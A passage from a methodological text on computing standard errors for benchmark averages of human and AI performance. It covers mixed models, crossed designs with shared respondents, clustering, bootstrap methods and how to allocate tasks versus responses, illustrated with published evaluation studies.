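If every task has the same number of responses and the tasks share no other source of error, the simple mixed model usually gives the same standard error for the average as the task means alone. The fitted standard error is √[(τ² + σ²/*m*)/*n*]. The estimate of τ² is *S*² − σ²/*m*, so σ²/*m* cancels and leaves √(*S*²/*n*).

McNabb and Murayama (2021) make this argument for neuroscience in *Unnecessary reliance on multilevel modelling to analyse nested data in neuroscience*. (A multilevel model is a mixed model with nested groups.) A typical experiment measures ten cells from each of 12 mice, so a mouse corresponds to a task and a cell to a response. They simulated data of this shape and compared two groups of mice, first with a mixed model and then with an ordinary *t*-test on the mouse averages. Both methods gave a *t* statistic of 2.68.

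Earlier research had claimed that analyzing averages could reduce a study's statistical power, its chance of detecting a real effect, by 40%. McNabb and Murayama traced this to the significance test that the earlier researchers had used with the mixed model. That test produces too many false positives when there are few groups. With a more suitable test, the mixed model's advantage disappeared.

Mixed models can also fail to fit properly. When McNabb and Murayama simulated small samples with an intraclass correlation of 0.1, more than 20% of the fits were *singular*, which typically means that the estimated variance between groups was zero. With a correlation of 0.5, less than 0.7% were. Human answers may well have a correlation low enough to cause this problem, since those for *Humanity's First Exam* imply one between 0.16 and 0.20.

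If the estimate of τ² is zero, the mixed model's standard error equals the pooled one. In the earlier case where exactly two of four people solved every task, the task-mean standard error is zero, while the mixed model gives 0.090. The mixed model does better here because a different group of people would have given a slightly different average.

Bloom, Thieu and Bolger (2022) agree in *Commentary on Unnecessary reliance on multilevel modelling to analyse nested data* that the simple method need not lose power, but point out that singular fits largely disappear with Bayesian methods. A Bayesian analyst starts with a *prior* distribution over the unknown quantities and updates it with the data, so the analysis uses a range of values for τ² instead of settling on zero. They also object that averages alone exaggerate how much groups differ. However, subtracting σ²/*m* corrects this without a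 mixed model.

The two sides disagree less about complicated designs. McNabb and Murayama accept that mixed models are more suitable for data with more than two levels, or for crossed designs, which may need a random effect for respondents as well as tasks. They also recommend logistic mixed models for successes and failures. However, the proof for the task-mean standard error holds for any distribution of responses, so it still applies to the average success rate.

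### Unequal numbers of responses

The equivalence breaks down when some tasks have more responses than others, because the two methods then weight the tasks differently. An analyst can give every task equal weight, weight each task by its number of responses *mᵢ*, or weight it by its precision:

*wᵢ* = 1/(τ² + σ²/*mᵢ*).

Weighting task means by the number of responses is the same as averaging all the responses together. A linear mixed model estimates μ by weighting each task mean by its precision, the inverse of its variance. These weights give the average the smallest possible variance if the number of responses per task is unrelated to difficulty and σ² is the same for every task.

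Precision weights lie between equal weights and weights proportional to the number of responses. They become equal when people always agree (σ² = 0) and proportional when tasks don't differ (τ² = 0). However many responses a task has, it counts at most (τ² + σ²)/τ² times as much as a task with one response. With the variances from the eight tasks, that limit is 2.7 times.

The choice of weights can change what the average measures. Suppose nine people attempt an easy task and all succeed, while one person attempts a hard task and fails. Weighting the two tasks equally gives an average of 0.5, weighting them by number of responses gives 0.9, and precision weights with τ² = 0.097 and σ² = 0.167 give 0.70.

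Collecting more tasks would not make these estimates agree. For example, if half of the tasks in a large population are easy, with a 90% success rate and nine responses each, and half are hard, with a 10% success rate and one response each, average performance over tasks is 0.50. As the number of tasks grows, the average weighted by responses approaches 0.82 and the one weighted by precision approaches 0.58. Both give hard tasks less weight than easy ones, so they are biased estimates of average performance over tasks, and their standard errors do not account for this bias.

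The benefit of precision weights is often small. Suppose four of eight tasks have one response each and the other four have seven each, with the variances from the example and counts unrelated to difficulty. The last column of the table gives the standard error under each choice of weights.

| Weights | Average in the two-task example | Long-run average in the population with a true average of 0.50 | Standard error with eight tasks |
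| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.155 |
| By number of responses | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.155 |
| By precision | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.144 |

Precision weights reduce the standard error by 7% here, and weighting by the number of responses doesn't reduce it at all. If the target is average performance over tasks, a hard task that few people attempted should count as much as any other. Bloom and colleagues object that analyzing averages gives too much weight to small groups, which is a fair criticism if the only aim is a small variance.

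If tasks are weighted equally, the task-mean formula √(*S*²/*n*) remains valid when response counts differ, even if the counts depend on difficulty. This is a looser condition than the one given earlier. Each task, together with its number of responses, is still an independent draw from the same population, so the task means all have the same expected value and variance.

This can fail if some tasks have no responses, or if the number of responses depends on how people did. An average over METR's software tasks, for example, would leave out the 21 without human attempts, which may be unusually long or hard. If researchers keep recruiting people for a task until one succeeds, and each has a 50% chance, the expected task mean is 0.69 instead of 0.50. Researchers cause a similar bias if they discard the attempts of people who quit because they were failing.

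McNabb and Murayama suggest weighting by the inverse of each group's own variance when group sizes differ a lot. This is risky when each task has only a few successes and failures. Tasks 1, 2 and 8 in the example have a sample variance of zero, so these weights would favor tasks on which people agreed by chance. Using the average σ² for every task avoids this problem.

A Bayesian model can also compensate for small counts by drawing on prior knowledge, but the prior may then determine the result. Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024) give an example in *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Two AI models answer three sets of 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. Both get exactly half right on the two large sets. On the small set, model A gets 100 right and model B gets 115. Model B's true success rate on that set is 52.5%, against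 50% for model A.

A bootstrap interval for A's average minus B's runs from −0.059 to 0.0097. It includes zero, so it doesn't show which model is better. The Bayesian interval runs from −0.021 to −0.003, which correctly indicates that B is better. But the prior has as much weight as roughly 4,000 earlier answers per set for each model, and it puts B's success rate at about 52.5% and A's at 50%. This prior is so strong that the interval would still have been below zero if B had got exactly half of every set right.

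### Small numbers of tasks

The other case where the choice of method matters is a study with few tasks. The usual multiplier of 1.96 assumes that the standard error is known, but with eight tasks *S*² is itself a rough estimate. The *t* distribution allows for this by using a larger multiplier, which depends on *n* − 1. For eight tasks it is 2.365, so the 95% interval is

0.5625 ± 2.365 × 0.132, or 0.25 to 0.87.

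With the multiplier of 1.96, the interval was 0.30 to 0.82. At 30 tasks the multiplier is 2.045, and the correction hardly matters.

The *t* interval is exact if the task means follow a normal distribution, but that distribution is a poor approximation when most of the means are close to 0 or 1. For example, if seven of eight tasks each have a mean of 1.00 and the eighth has a mean of 0.75, the interval runs from 0.89 to 1.04, although no success rate can exceed 1. If all eight means are 1.00, the standard error is zero and the interval has no width.

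Such an interval can be badly wrong. If everyone can solve 95% of the tasks in a population and nobody can solve the other 5%, a random sample of eight tasks has a 66% chance of containing none of the impossible ones. The interval is then the single point 1.00, which misses the true average of 0.95. More respondents would not help, because the missing information is about tasks.

Bowyer and colleagues ran simulations to see how often this kind of failure matters in AI evaluations. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, with one success or failure per question, and generated 80,000 data sets with true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. Nominal 95% intervals based on the normal distribution contained the true rate too rarely, only 92.5% of the time even with 100 questions. Bootstrap intervals also did poorly. On real tests with 15 and 20 questions, some of the normal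 intervals had zero width and others extended below 0 or above 1.

They also tried *t* intervals for the difference between two AI models. These contained the true difference more often, but with very few questions they were more than 1 wide, which Bowyer and colleagues consider useless. The interval from 0.25 to 0.87 is not much more informative, but eight tasks may be too few to justify a narrower one without further assumptions.

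For one response per question, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every success rate θ for which the observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from θ itself, as √(θ(1 − θ)/*n*). It therefore has some width even when every answer is correct. The Bayesian interval starts from a prior in which all success rates are equally likely. If a model answers all 20 questions correctly, both methods give a lower limit of about 0.84, whereas the normal interval runs from 1 to 1.

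These methods assume independent responses, so they don't suit tasks with several answers each. The Wilson interval for 18 successes in 32 responses runs from 0.39 to 0.72, but calculating it this way wrongly treats the pooled responses as independent.

For grouped data, Bowyer and colleagues propose a Bayesian model that also suits data with several human answers per task. Each task's success rate comes from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and here has mean θ, the overall average. A second parameter, *d*, controls how similar the tasks are. The variance of the task rates is θ(1 − θ)/(*d* + 1), so the intraclass correlation is 1/(*d* + 1). The analyst gives θ and *d* prior distributions, and the resulting interval reflects uncertainty about both. In their simulations of grouped data, this was the only method with the right coverage at every sample size they tried.

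The test favored this model because Bowyer and colleagues generated the data from the distributions that the model assumes. In further tests they changed the distribution of θ, and the intervals stayed close to the right coverage, but they did not report changing the distribution of *d*. The prior for *d* can matter a lot when there are few tasks. It gives a 63% chance to an intraclass correlation above 0.5 and only a 2% chance to one below 0.2. The human answers to *Humanity's First Exam* have an intraclass correlation below 0.2, so for similar data with few tasks this prior would probably make the interval too wide. An analyst could instead base the prior on earlier studies of people and check how much the interval changes under other reasonable priors.

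## When the same people answer several tasks

So far, the eight-task example has used 32 different people, four for each task. Few studies recruit that way, because someone who has signed up and read the instructions can usually answer many tasks, so it is cheaper to keep a few people for the whole set. In a *crossed* design, unlike a nested one, the same people answer all the tasks. Responses to different tasks are then no longer independent, and the task-mean standard error leaves out part of the uncertainty.

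### The variance with shared respondents

Write the response of person *j* to task *i* as

*Y*ᵢⱼ = μ + *a*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ + *e*ᵢⱼ.

As before, μ is the average over the population of tasks and people, and the task effect *a*ᵢ has variance τ². The new term is the *respondent effect* *b*ⱼ, which is how much better (or more lenient) person *j* is than the average person across all tasks, and it has variance ω². The residual *e*ᵢⱼ has variance σ_e² and contains whatever remains, including luck on the day and any special talent person *j* has for task *i*. The within-task variance used so far is σ² = ω² + σ_e².

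If *P* people each answer all *n* tasks once, the overall average is μ plus the average task effect, the average respondent effect and the average residual. There are *n* task effects, *P* respondent effects and *nP* residuals, all independent, so

Var(*A*) = τ²/*n* + ω²/*P* + σ_e²/(*nP*).

The middle term depends only on the number of people. Suppose four people answered all eight tasks and ω² is 0.02, so people's success rates have a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. The middle term is then 0.02/4 = 0.005. With 32 different people, it would be 0.02/32, or about 0.0006.

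### Why the spread of the task means misses it

In the crossed design, the mean of task *i* is

*X*ᵢ = μ + *a*ᵢ + *b̄* + *ē*ᵢ,

where *b̄* is the average respondent effect and *ē*ᵢ is the average residual on that task. Every task has the same *b̄*, because the same people answered all of them. The sample variance *S*² uses only the differences *X*ᵢ − *A*, and *b̄* cancels from each one. On average, then, *S*² equals τ² + σ_e²/*P*, and

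E[*S*²/*n*] = τ²/*n* + σ_e²/(*nP*).

This is the correct variance without ω²/*P*.

In a nested design, the average respondent effect differs from task to task, which adds ω²/*m* to *S*² and therefore ω²/(*nm*) to *S*²/*n*. Since a nested design has *P* = *nm* people, this is again ω²/*P*. People contribute ω²/*P* to the true variance in both designs, but the variation among task means reflects this contribution only in the nested design.

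When the same four people answer all eight tasks, the correct variance is 0.1384/8 + 0.005 = 0.0223, which raises the standard error from 0.132 to 0.149. Adding tasks would not remove the difference, as the table shows for the same four people and the same variances. The last column shows how often nominal 95% intervals based on the task means alone would contain the target.

| Tasks | Task-mean standard error | Correct standard error | Actual coverage |
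| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0.132 | 0.149 | 92% |
| 80 | 0.042 | 0.082 | 68% |
| 800 | 0.013 | 0.072 | 28% |

With only four people, the correct standard error cannot fall below √0.005 = 0.071. Messing found the same pattern with AI judges that rated every item.

Many designs lie between the two extremes. For example, eight people might each answer four of the eight tasks, so every task still gets four answers but any two tasks share only some of their respondents. In general, *S*²/*n* is too small by exactly the average covariance between two different task means. Call that covariance *c* and the variance of one task mean *V*. The variance of the average is *V*/*n* + (*n* − 1)*c*/*n*, and the expected value of *S*²/*n* is (*V* − *c*)/*n*. Subtracting the second from the first leaves *c*.

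If two tasks share *s* of their *m* respondents, their means have covariance *s*ω²/*m*². When everyone answers every task, *s* = *m* = *P* and the covariance is ω²/*P*, as before. If eight people answer four tasks each, two tasks share 1.71 people on average. Then *c* is 1.71 × 0.02/16 = 0.0021, and the standard error is 0.139.

The fixed-task standard error has the same problem, and it can be worse there. The formula σ²/(*nm*), which assumes independent responses across tasks, gave a standard error of 0.072. When the same four people answer all eight tasks, the correct variance for a claim about these tasks is ω²/*P* + σ_e²/(*nP*) = 0.005 + 0.0046, which gives a standard error of 0.098. The missing variance is about the same size as before, but it is a larger share of the total because there is no between-task variance.

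### Estimating the respondent variance

An analyst can estimate ω² if the data record who gave each answer. Suppose the task totals are the same as before and the four people answered as follows, with 1 for a success.

| Person | Task 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.750 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.750 |
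| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.375 |

The four success rates have a sample variance of 0.0469. Part of that is noise, since each rate rests on only eight answers. To estimate the noise, subtract the task mean and the person's mean from each response and add back the overall average. The squares of the results sum to 2.875. Dividing by (*n* − 1)(*P* − 1) = 21 gives 0.137 for σ_e², so

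ω² ≈ 0.0469 − 0.137/8 = 0.030.

The variance of the average is then 0.1384/8 + 0.030/4 = 0.0247, and the standard error is 0.157.

This estimate of ω² is very rough because it comes from only four people, and a significance test would not reject ω² = 0 at the 5% level. But leaving the term out means assuming that ω² is zero, and the large differences among these people give little reason to believe that.

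If a data set doesn't record who gave which answer, an analyst can't do the calculation but can still use a plausible ω² from a similar study and check how much the standard error changes.

### Two-way clustering

The clustered standard error for groups of tasks allows for only one grouping. *Robust Inference with Multi-way Clustering* (Cameron, Gelbach and Miller, 2006) extends it to overlapping groupings, such as by task and by person. The analyst computes one clustered variance with responses grouped by task and another with responses grouped by person, adds them, and subtracts the variance with responses grouped by each combination of task and person.

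Counting pairs of responses shows why the subtraction is necessary. The 32 responses form 1,024 ordered pairs, of which 128 share a task and 256 share a person. The 32 pairs that match a response with itself are in both groups, so adding the groups counts them twice. After subtracting them once, 352 pairs remain. Pairs sharing a task contribute τ², pairs sharing a person contribute ω², and the 32 self-pairs also contribute σ_e². The total is

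(128τ² + 256ω² + 32σ_e²)/1,024 = τ²/8 + ω²/4 + σ_e²/32,

which is the variance derived above. The method needs no assumption about the shape of any distribution, and it still works when people answer different numbers of tasks.

This method needs many tasks and many people. For the table of answers above, the squared sums are 15.5 by task, 9 by person and 7.875 by single response. The variance is (15.5 + 9 − 7.875)/1,024 = 0.0162, so the standard error is 0.127. That is smaller than 0.157, the task-mean standard error it is supposed to correct. Multiplying each part by the usual adjustment for the number of groups raises the estimate only to 0.145. The estimate is low because the deviations are taken from the observed average instead of the unknown μ, which matters a lot with four people and very little with hundreds.

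The result can be negative. If exactly two people had solved each task and each person had solved exactly four tasks, the sums by task and by person would all be zero, leaving only the subtracted term.

### Resampling tasks and people

A bootstrap for crossed data has to resample both tasks and people. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) describes a version that draws tasks with replacement, separately draws people with replacement, and keeps every response that a drawn person gave to a drawn task. If person A is drawn twice, all of A's answers to those tasks count twice, so the replicates vary with the people chosen as well as the tasks.

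*Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) cites McCullagh's 2000 proof that no resampling method, including the bootstrap, gives exactly the correct variance for crossed random effects. It recommends Owen's method because that method's errors are usually mild and make the variance too large rather than too small.

The pigeonhole bootstrap is cautious because it counts the residual noise, σ_e²/(*nP*), three times instead of once. Redrawing the tasks adds it, redrawing the people adds it again, and the combination of the two adds it a third time. For the four people above, the pigeonhole bootstrap gives a standard error of 0.164, against 0.157 from the variance components. With larger samples the extra noise usually matters less, because τ²/*n* and ω²/*P* shrink more slowly than σ_e²/(*nP*). Owen and Eckles, in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011),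 showed that a related method, which gives tasks and people random weights instead of redrawing them, is also nearly correct when no single task or person supplies a large share of the data.

By contrast, the hierarchical bootstrap redraws responses separately within each task, so it treats one person's answers to different tasks as independent. It therefore leaves out nearly all of ω²/*P*.

### Crossed random effects

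The third remedy is to fit the equation for *Y*ᵢⱼ as a mixed model with random effects for tasks and respondents. When everyone answers every task and no estimated variance is negative, restricted maximum likelihood gives the estimates calculated by hand above, and so a standard error of 0.157. The model also works when answers are missing or people did different numbers of tasks. It then weights the responses unequally, which has the consequences described for unequal numbers of responses per task.

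The respondent variance can be the largest component in a study. *Too Late to Prune* (2026), an experiment on generative AI and creative decisions in teams, fitted a crossed model to ratings of the teams' proposals. The estimated variances were 1.089 between raters, 0.208 between teams, 0.084 between proposals from the same team, and 0.629 for the residual. Differences between raters therefore accounted for over half of the variance of a single rating. Because the study had only four raters, any estimate of the average rating that other raters would give has a standard error of at least √(1.089/4) = 0.52 points, however many teams take part.

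The experiment focused on differences between conditions, and its estimates of these were much more precise. For the timing of the AI's involvement, the difference was 0.39 points, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.67. A strict rater lowers the scores in both conditions, so the effect of strictness mostly cancels out when they are compared.

Differences between raters cancel completely only if the raters differ in how strict they are but agree about how much better one condition is. The four raters in the audiologist study, for example, disagreed widely about how far the AI outperformed the human audiologists. Such differences do not cancel, and adding cases or giving stricter instructions about the scale may not remove them. A mixed model includes them as a *random slope*, an effect of the condition that varies from rater to rater.

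### Words as a fixed effect

Psychologists met this problem first, with the roles of people and tasks reversed. They usually average each person's responses over the words or pictures and then look at the spread of those averages. That spread includes ω²/*P* but not τ²/*n*. Clark's 1973 paper on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy is about this omission.

The error gets worse as researchers recruit more people. With enough people, a test that treats the words as fixed will detect differences between, say, the study's nouns and verbs that are due only to which words happened to be chosen. Chang and Lane (2016), in *Generalizing across stimuli as well as subjects*, credit Clark with the point that the chance of a false positive approaches 1 as the number of people grows.

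They illustrate this with invented ratings of ice cream and cake. Three people rate three flavors of ice cream, and three others rate three flavors of cake. In the first data set, the flavors' average ratings are 6.33, 6.33 and 6.00 for ice cream and 4.00, 4.00 and 4.33 for cake. In the second, they are 8.00, 5.33 and 5.33 for ice cream and 2.00, 2.33 and 8.00 for cake. Each person's average is the same in both data sets, so a test on those averages gives *p* = 0.024 both times. A mixed model with random effects for people and flavors gives *p* = 0.024 for the first data set and 0.384 for the second, where a different choice of flavors could easily have reversed the result.

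Clark's remedy was an approximate test called quasi-*F*. Many researchers instead ran one test on the people's averages and another on the words' averages. Chang and Lane explain why passing both is not enough. The first test shows that the effect holds for other people with the same words, and the second that it holds for other words with the same people, but neither shows that it holds for other people with other words. *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, by Forster and Dickinson, reports simulations in which tests that allowed for only one source of variation produced at least ten times the intended rate of false positives in extreme cases. Quasi-*F* was very conservative when items or people varied little.

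Mixed-model software later made the approximations unnecessary. Baayen, Davidson and Bates (2008) introduced many language researchers to crossed random effects for people and items. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, did the same for social psychology, where researchers often treat a few photographs of faces as if they represented whole groups of people. Judd and colleagues reanalyzed well-known data sets to show the advantages of the approach.

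Researchers were slow to change their methods. Chang and Lane checked two 2015 issues of a leading journal on learning and memory. Of 54 articles, 34 aimed to generalize to both people and stimuli, and only 12 of those used a suitable mixed model.

AI researchers who average over people and then use the spread of the tasks make Clark's error with the roles exchanged.

### When the people are the whole target

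Some studies do not need to generalize to other people, or to other items. For example, a company may have four moderators who make every decision about what to remove from its website. If the question is how those four will perform on future posts, their average skill is part of the answer, so the standard error should not include ω²/*P*. The task-mean standard error is then correct.

Judd and colleagues give a similarly conditional warning in their 2017 review, *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*. They object to ignoring a source of variation "if the goal is to reach conclusions that generalize to both".

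For the four people and eight tasks above, there are four possible targets and four standard errors for the same average of 0.5625.

| Claim covers | Variance | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| These people on these tasks | σ_e²/(*nP*) | 0.065 |
| Other people on these tasks | ω²/*P* + σ_e²/(*nP*) | 0.108 |
| These people on other tasks | τ²/*n* + σ_e²/(*nP*) | 0.132 |
| Other people on other tasks | τ²/*n* + ω²/*P* + σ_e²/(*nP*) | 0.157 |

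The second row uses only the spread of the four people's success rates (0.0469/4), and the third uses only the spread of the eight task means.

The finite-population correction also applies to people. If the four moderators were a random sample from a staff of ten, the analyst would multiply ω²/*P* by 1 − 4/10, and the standard error for other tasks would be 0.148.

Baayen and colleagues answered the reply for language by pointing out that there are so many possible words and sentences that the materials in an experiment must usually be a sample. The case for treating people as a sample seems at least as strong, because researchers who report "human performance" rarely mean the performance of the particular students who answered the advertisement. If they do mean that, the row for "these people on other tasks" is the right one, and the text should name the group.

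### Thirty people and the same sixty puzzles

*StateSight* (Lin, 2026) tested AI models and people on three kinds of spatial puzzle, such as working out which faces will be opposite each other once a cube is folded. Each model attempted 300 puzzles of each kind. Thirty adults all answered the same 60 puzzles, 20 of each kind, and averaged 80.8%, 68.8% and 64.3% accuracy on the three kinds. Lin calculated the intervals for human accuracy from the 30 people's individual accuracies.

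These intervals correspond to the second row of the table above. They cover the uncertainty from which 30 people took part, but not from which 20 puzzles of each kind were used. The 60 puzzles varied in difficulty. At least 80% of people solved each of 19 puzzles, and fewer than 70% solved each of another 22.

Lin presents the human test as a check that the puzzles are understandable, not as an estimate of ability in the population, and treats the gaps between people and models as descriptive. This is sensible because the people and the models faced different numbers of puzzles. A comparison over all 300 puzzles of one kind would also need to include a between-task term in the uncertainty of the human average. If the puzzles' true success rates had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points (an assumed figure), that term alone would add a standard error of about 4 points, after correcting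 for having tested 20 of the 300 puzzles. The smallest gap between people and a model was 21.5 points, so the ranking would probably not change, but an interval around the gap would be noticeably wider.

### Five people and 37 questions

Leelawat and Griffin (2026), in *Watson & Holmes*, did account for both sources. They adapted a detective board game into a test with 37 questions about 11 cases. Five computer science undergraduates each solved all the cases, and an automated grader scored their answers from 0 to 3 as the students uncovered more clues. Their overall scores were 0.89, 1.29, 1.55, 1.61 and 1.80, and the average was 1.43. The standard deviation between people was 0.35, so the choice of people alone gives that average a standard error of 0.16.

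Leelawat and Griffin expressed each AI model's score as a percentile of the distribution of human scores, which they assumed to be normal. They then bootstrapped the people, the questions and the model's repeated runs, first separately and then together. The table shows the 95% intervals for two models.

| Source of variation | GPT-5 (estimate: 98th percentile) | GPT-4.1 (estimate: 53rd percentile) |
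| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs | 96–98 | 45–61 |
| Questions | 90–100 | 34–71 |
| People | 93–100 | 1–82 |
| All three | 86–100 | 0–91 |

GPT-4.1 is near the middle of the human range, and the five people contributed by far the most uncertainty to its result. The combined interval is almost uninformative, even though the model answered every question five times. Leelawat and Griffin say that people and questions contribute roughly equal uncertainty, which fits GPT-5 but not GPT-4.1. When the average moves, the percentile of a model near it changes quickly, whereas a model near the top has little room to rise.

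Even the combined intervals are probably too narrow. The bootstrap redraws questions as if they were independent, but two to five of them concern the same case, and someone who misunderstands a case is likely to get several of its questions wrong. A bootstrap with only five people also understates the variance between people by about a fifth. The reported percentiles have a similar flaw, because they match a standard deviation calculated by dividing by five, the number of people, instead of four. Dividing by four, as is usual, would put GPT-5 at about the 97th percentile.

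### Raters who judge many conversations

The direct test is to analyze the same data twice, once taking into account which answers came from the same person and once ignoring it. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) does this for ratings used to compare AI models. In one of its data sets, the same 123 people rated the safety of all 350 conversations with chatbots.

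They simulated two models by resampling the human ratings, then randomly altered 30% of one model's ratings so that it was known to be worse. They computed how often a difference as large as the one between the two models would arise if their ratings were mixed at random. In one version, they drew a single set of raters and used it for every conversation. In the other, they drew raters separately for each conversation, which treats one person's ratings of different conversations as unrelated.

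With 5,000 ratings (40 for each of 125 conversations), the *p*-value for accuracy was 0.019 when the researchers ignored who the raters were and 0.045 when they kept track. Accuracy here means agreement with the raters' most common answer. For the average absolute error with 1,000 ratings, the *p*-value rose from 0.020 to 0.032. All of these are below the usual threshold of 0.05. When the researchers made the difference between the models smaller by altering only 20% of the ratings, 25,000 ratings were enough for a significant difference in accuracy if they ignored the raters' identities, but even 50,000 were not enough if they kept track.

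The second data set contains social media comments rated for toxicity. The original researchers divided the comments into batches of 20 and had the same people rate every comment in a batch. When Pandita and colleagues allowed for the batches, the number of ratings needed for a significant result rose from 500 to 2,500 on four of their eight measures, including accuracy, and from 500 to 1,000 on three others.

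The fivefold increase is approximate because only a few totals were tested, with none between 1,000 and 2,500. Resampling batches also allows for similarities between the comments in a batch, so the increase may not be due to the raters alone. Because the simulated models consist of human ratings, differences between raters affect both the models' answers and the standard they are judged against. In a comparison of two real models rated by the same panel, more of those differences would cancel. The direction of the effect is clear, but its size will vary between studies.

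If nobody works on more than one batch, clustering by batch is enough to account for shared respondents, just as clustering by family is enough for families of tasks. This is simpler than two-way clustering and, with 100 or more batches, also avoids the problems two-way clustering has with few groups.

### One worker for each task

Clustering by person alone can be enough when each task belongs to one person. *HugAgent*, a benchmark by Li, Mo and colleagues (2025), tests whether AI models can predict an individual's opinions and how they change. Its 1,742 items come from 54 people, about 32 from each. The researchers therefore also ran a bootstrap that resampled people, keeping each person's items together. The gap between human consistency and the models' accuracy remained, but the intervals of closely ranked models overlapped.

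Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study with nearly the same structure, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They collected 60,845 ratings of AI work on tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what each occupation does. They used up to two written examples of each of 6,648 tasks, 12,078 in all. A worker with experience in the occupation read an example and rated responses from five of 41 AI models. The workers judged 60% of the responses good enough to use without edits.

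Dividing the ratings by the examples gives 5.04, so almost every example had just one rater, who scored all five responses. The 60,000 ratings are therefore not independent, and they can't be used to estimate how much two workers would disagree about the same response. The average can still have a valid standard error, as it could with the 100 tasks that had one response each.

Mertens and colleagues clustered their standard errors by participant. This accounts for a rater's strictness and, because each example has one rater, for the example's difficulty, which affects all five ratings. Neither matters much for the overall 60%. The pooled standard error would be 0.20 percentage points, and it would be 0.45 points if each worker's five ratings of an example always agreed and every example had a different worker. The effect is more important for small groups of occupations, such as farming,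 fishing and forestry, whose 175 ratings come from only about 35 examples.

The clustering doesn't account for similarity between two examples of the same O\*NET task rated by different workers. Even if such examples agreed completely, the standard error of the overall average would rise only to about 0.60 points, so this omission is also minor for that average.

The more serious gap concerns the AI models, because each one appears across many workers and tasks. When estimating the average of these 41 models, we can treat them as fixed. But Mertens and colleagues also estimated how fast AI is improving by relating success to the release dates of the leading models, and found gains of 7.9 to 10 percentage points a year. A model that is unusually good for its release date raises all of its ratings together, but clustering by participant treats ratings from different workers as independent.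 Adding workers would therefore reduce the trend's reported standard error even if the number of models stayed the same.

Two-way clustering by participant and model would include this variation, but it would be unreliable with few leading models, for the reason shown with the four people. Another option is a random effect for each model.

Neither method would correct the bias that can arise when the same worker rates the responses and estimates how long the task takes, as happened here. If strict raters tend to give longer time estimates, longer tasks will seem harder for AI than they are, or easier if strict raters tend to give shorter ones. Having different workers rate the responses and estimate the time would remove this bias.

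## Whether to add tasks or add answers per task

Researchers who can collect a fixed number of human answers can give many tasks to one or two people each, or fewer tasks to many people each. With *n* tasks and *m* answers per task, the variance of the plain average is τ²/*n* + σ²/(*nm*). If the total *nm* is fixed, the second term stays constant and the first shrinks with every added task. One answer per task is therefore best if new tasks cost nothing.

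The table uses the variances from the eight-task example and assumes that each of the 32 responses comes from a different person.

| Tasks | Responses per task | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 8 | 0.171 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.132 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.106 |
| 32 | 1 | 0.091 |

### When tasks cost money

Tasks are rarely free, because someone has to write them, check them and decide how to score them. Suppose each task costs *c*₁ and each response costs *c*₂, so a study costs *C* = *n*(*c*₁ + *c*₂*m*). Multiplying the variance by the cost removes *n*:

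Var(*A*) × *C* = (τ² + σ²/*m*)(*c*₁ + *c*₂*m*) = τ²*c*₁ + σ²*c*₂ + τ²*c*₂*m* + σ²*c*₁/*m*.

For a given budget, the design with the smallest product has the smallest variance. Only the last two terms depend on *m*. Their derivative, τ²*c*₂ − σ²*c*₁/*m*², is zero when

*m* = √(*c*₁σ²/(*c*₂τ²)).

If a task costs as much as ten responses, the optimal number of responses per task with the example's variances is √(10 × 0.167/0.097), or about 4. The formula does not include the total budget, so a study with a larger budget should add tasks and keep the same number of responses per task.

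Missing the optimum by a little costs almost nothing. At the same total cost, two responses per task would make the standard error 6% larger than four would, and eight would make it 5% larger. A single response would make it 22% larger. (One response per task remains best as long as a task costs less than about 1.2 responses.)

Noisier answers justify collecting more of them per task. In Kelly and colleagues' data for *Humanity's First Exam*, the variance within questions was four to five times the variance between them, so at the same prices the best number of answers per question would be six or seven. For the AI models that Zhou and colleagues ran repeatedly, it would be about two. Fewer answers per task are justified when each one is expensive. An attempt at one of Jaffe and Sherburn's research tasks cost $9,123 on average, and if writing another such task costs less than that, it makes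 little sense to pay for a third or fourth attempt at an existing one.

The formula also holds for a finite list of *N* tasks, because the finite population correction subtracts the same amount, τ²/*N*, from the variance of every design. Once the study includes all *N* tasks, any remaining money has to go to more responses.

When the claim covers only the observed tasks, the choice is which of them should get more answers. The fixed-task variance is smallest when the number of answers per task is proportional to the standard deviation of that task's answers. For example, a task that half of people solve should get five answers for every three given to a task that 90% solve. But researchers seldom know these standard deviations in advance, and estimates from a few answers are poor.

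Two studies of rating budgets also favored few ratings per item. In *Beyond Top Activations* (2025), crowd workers helped check written explanations of what single neurons in an AI model respond to. For most budgets, one way of combining the ratings gave the smallest expected error with two raters per input, and another did so with one rater. The researchers chose two raters per input and 90 inputs per neuron, at $0.004 per rating.

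*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) is about predicting how a panel of people will label emotions in conversations. Spreading labels evenly over all items beat concentrating them on fewer items in all 15 budget simulations, and the difference was significant in 14. Extra labels for the same item helped less and less, with the first improving the predictions about two and a half to three times as much as the second.

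### What single answers give up

With one response per task, an analyst can still report the task-mean standard error but can't estimate τ² and σ² separately. Without separate estimates, they can't calculate the fixed-task standard error, the reliability of a difficulty ranking or the best *m* for the next study.

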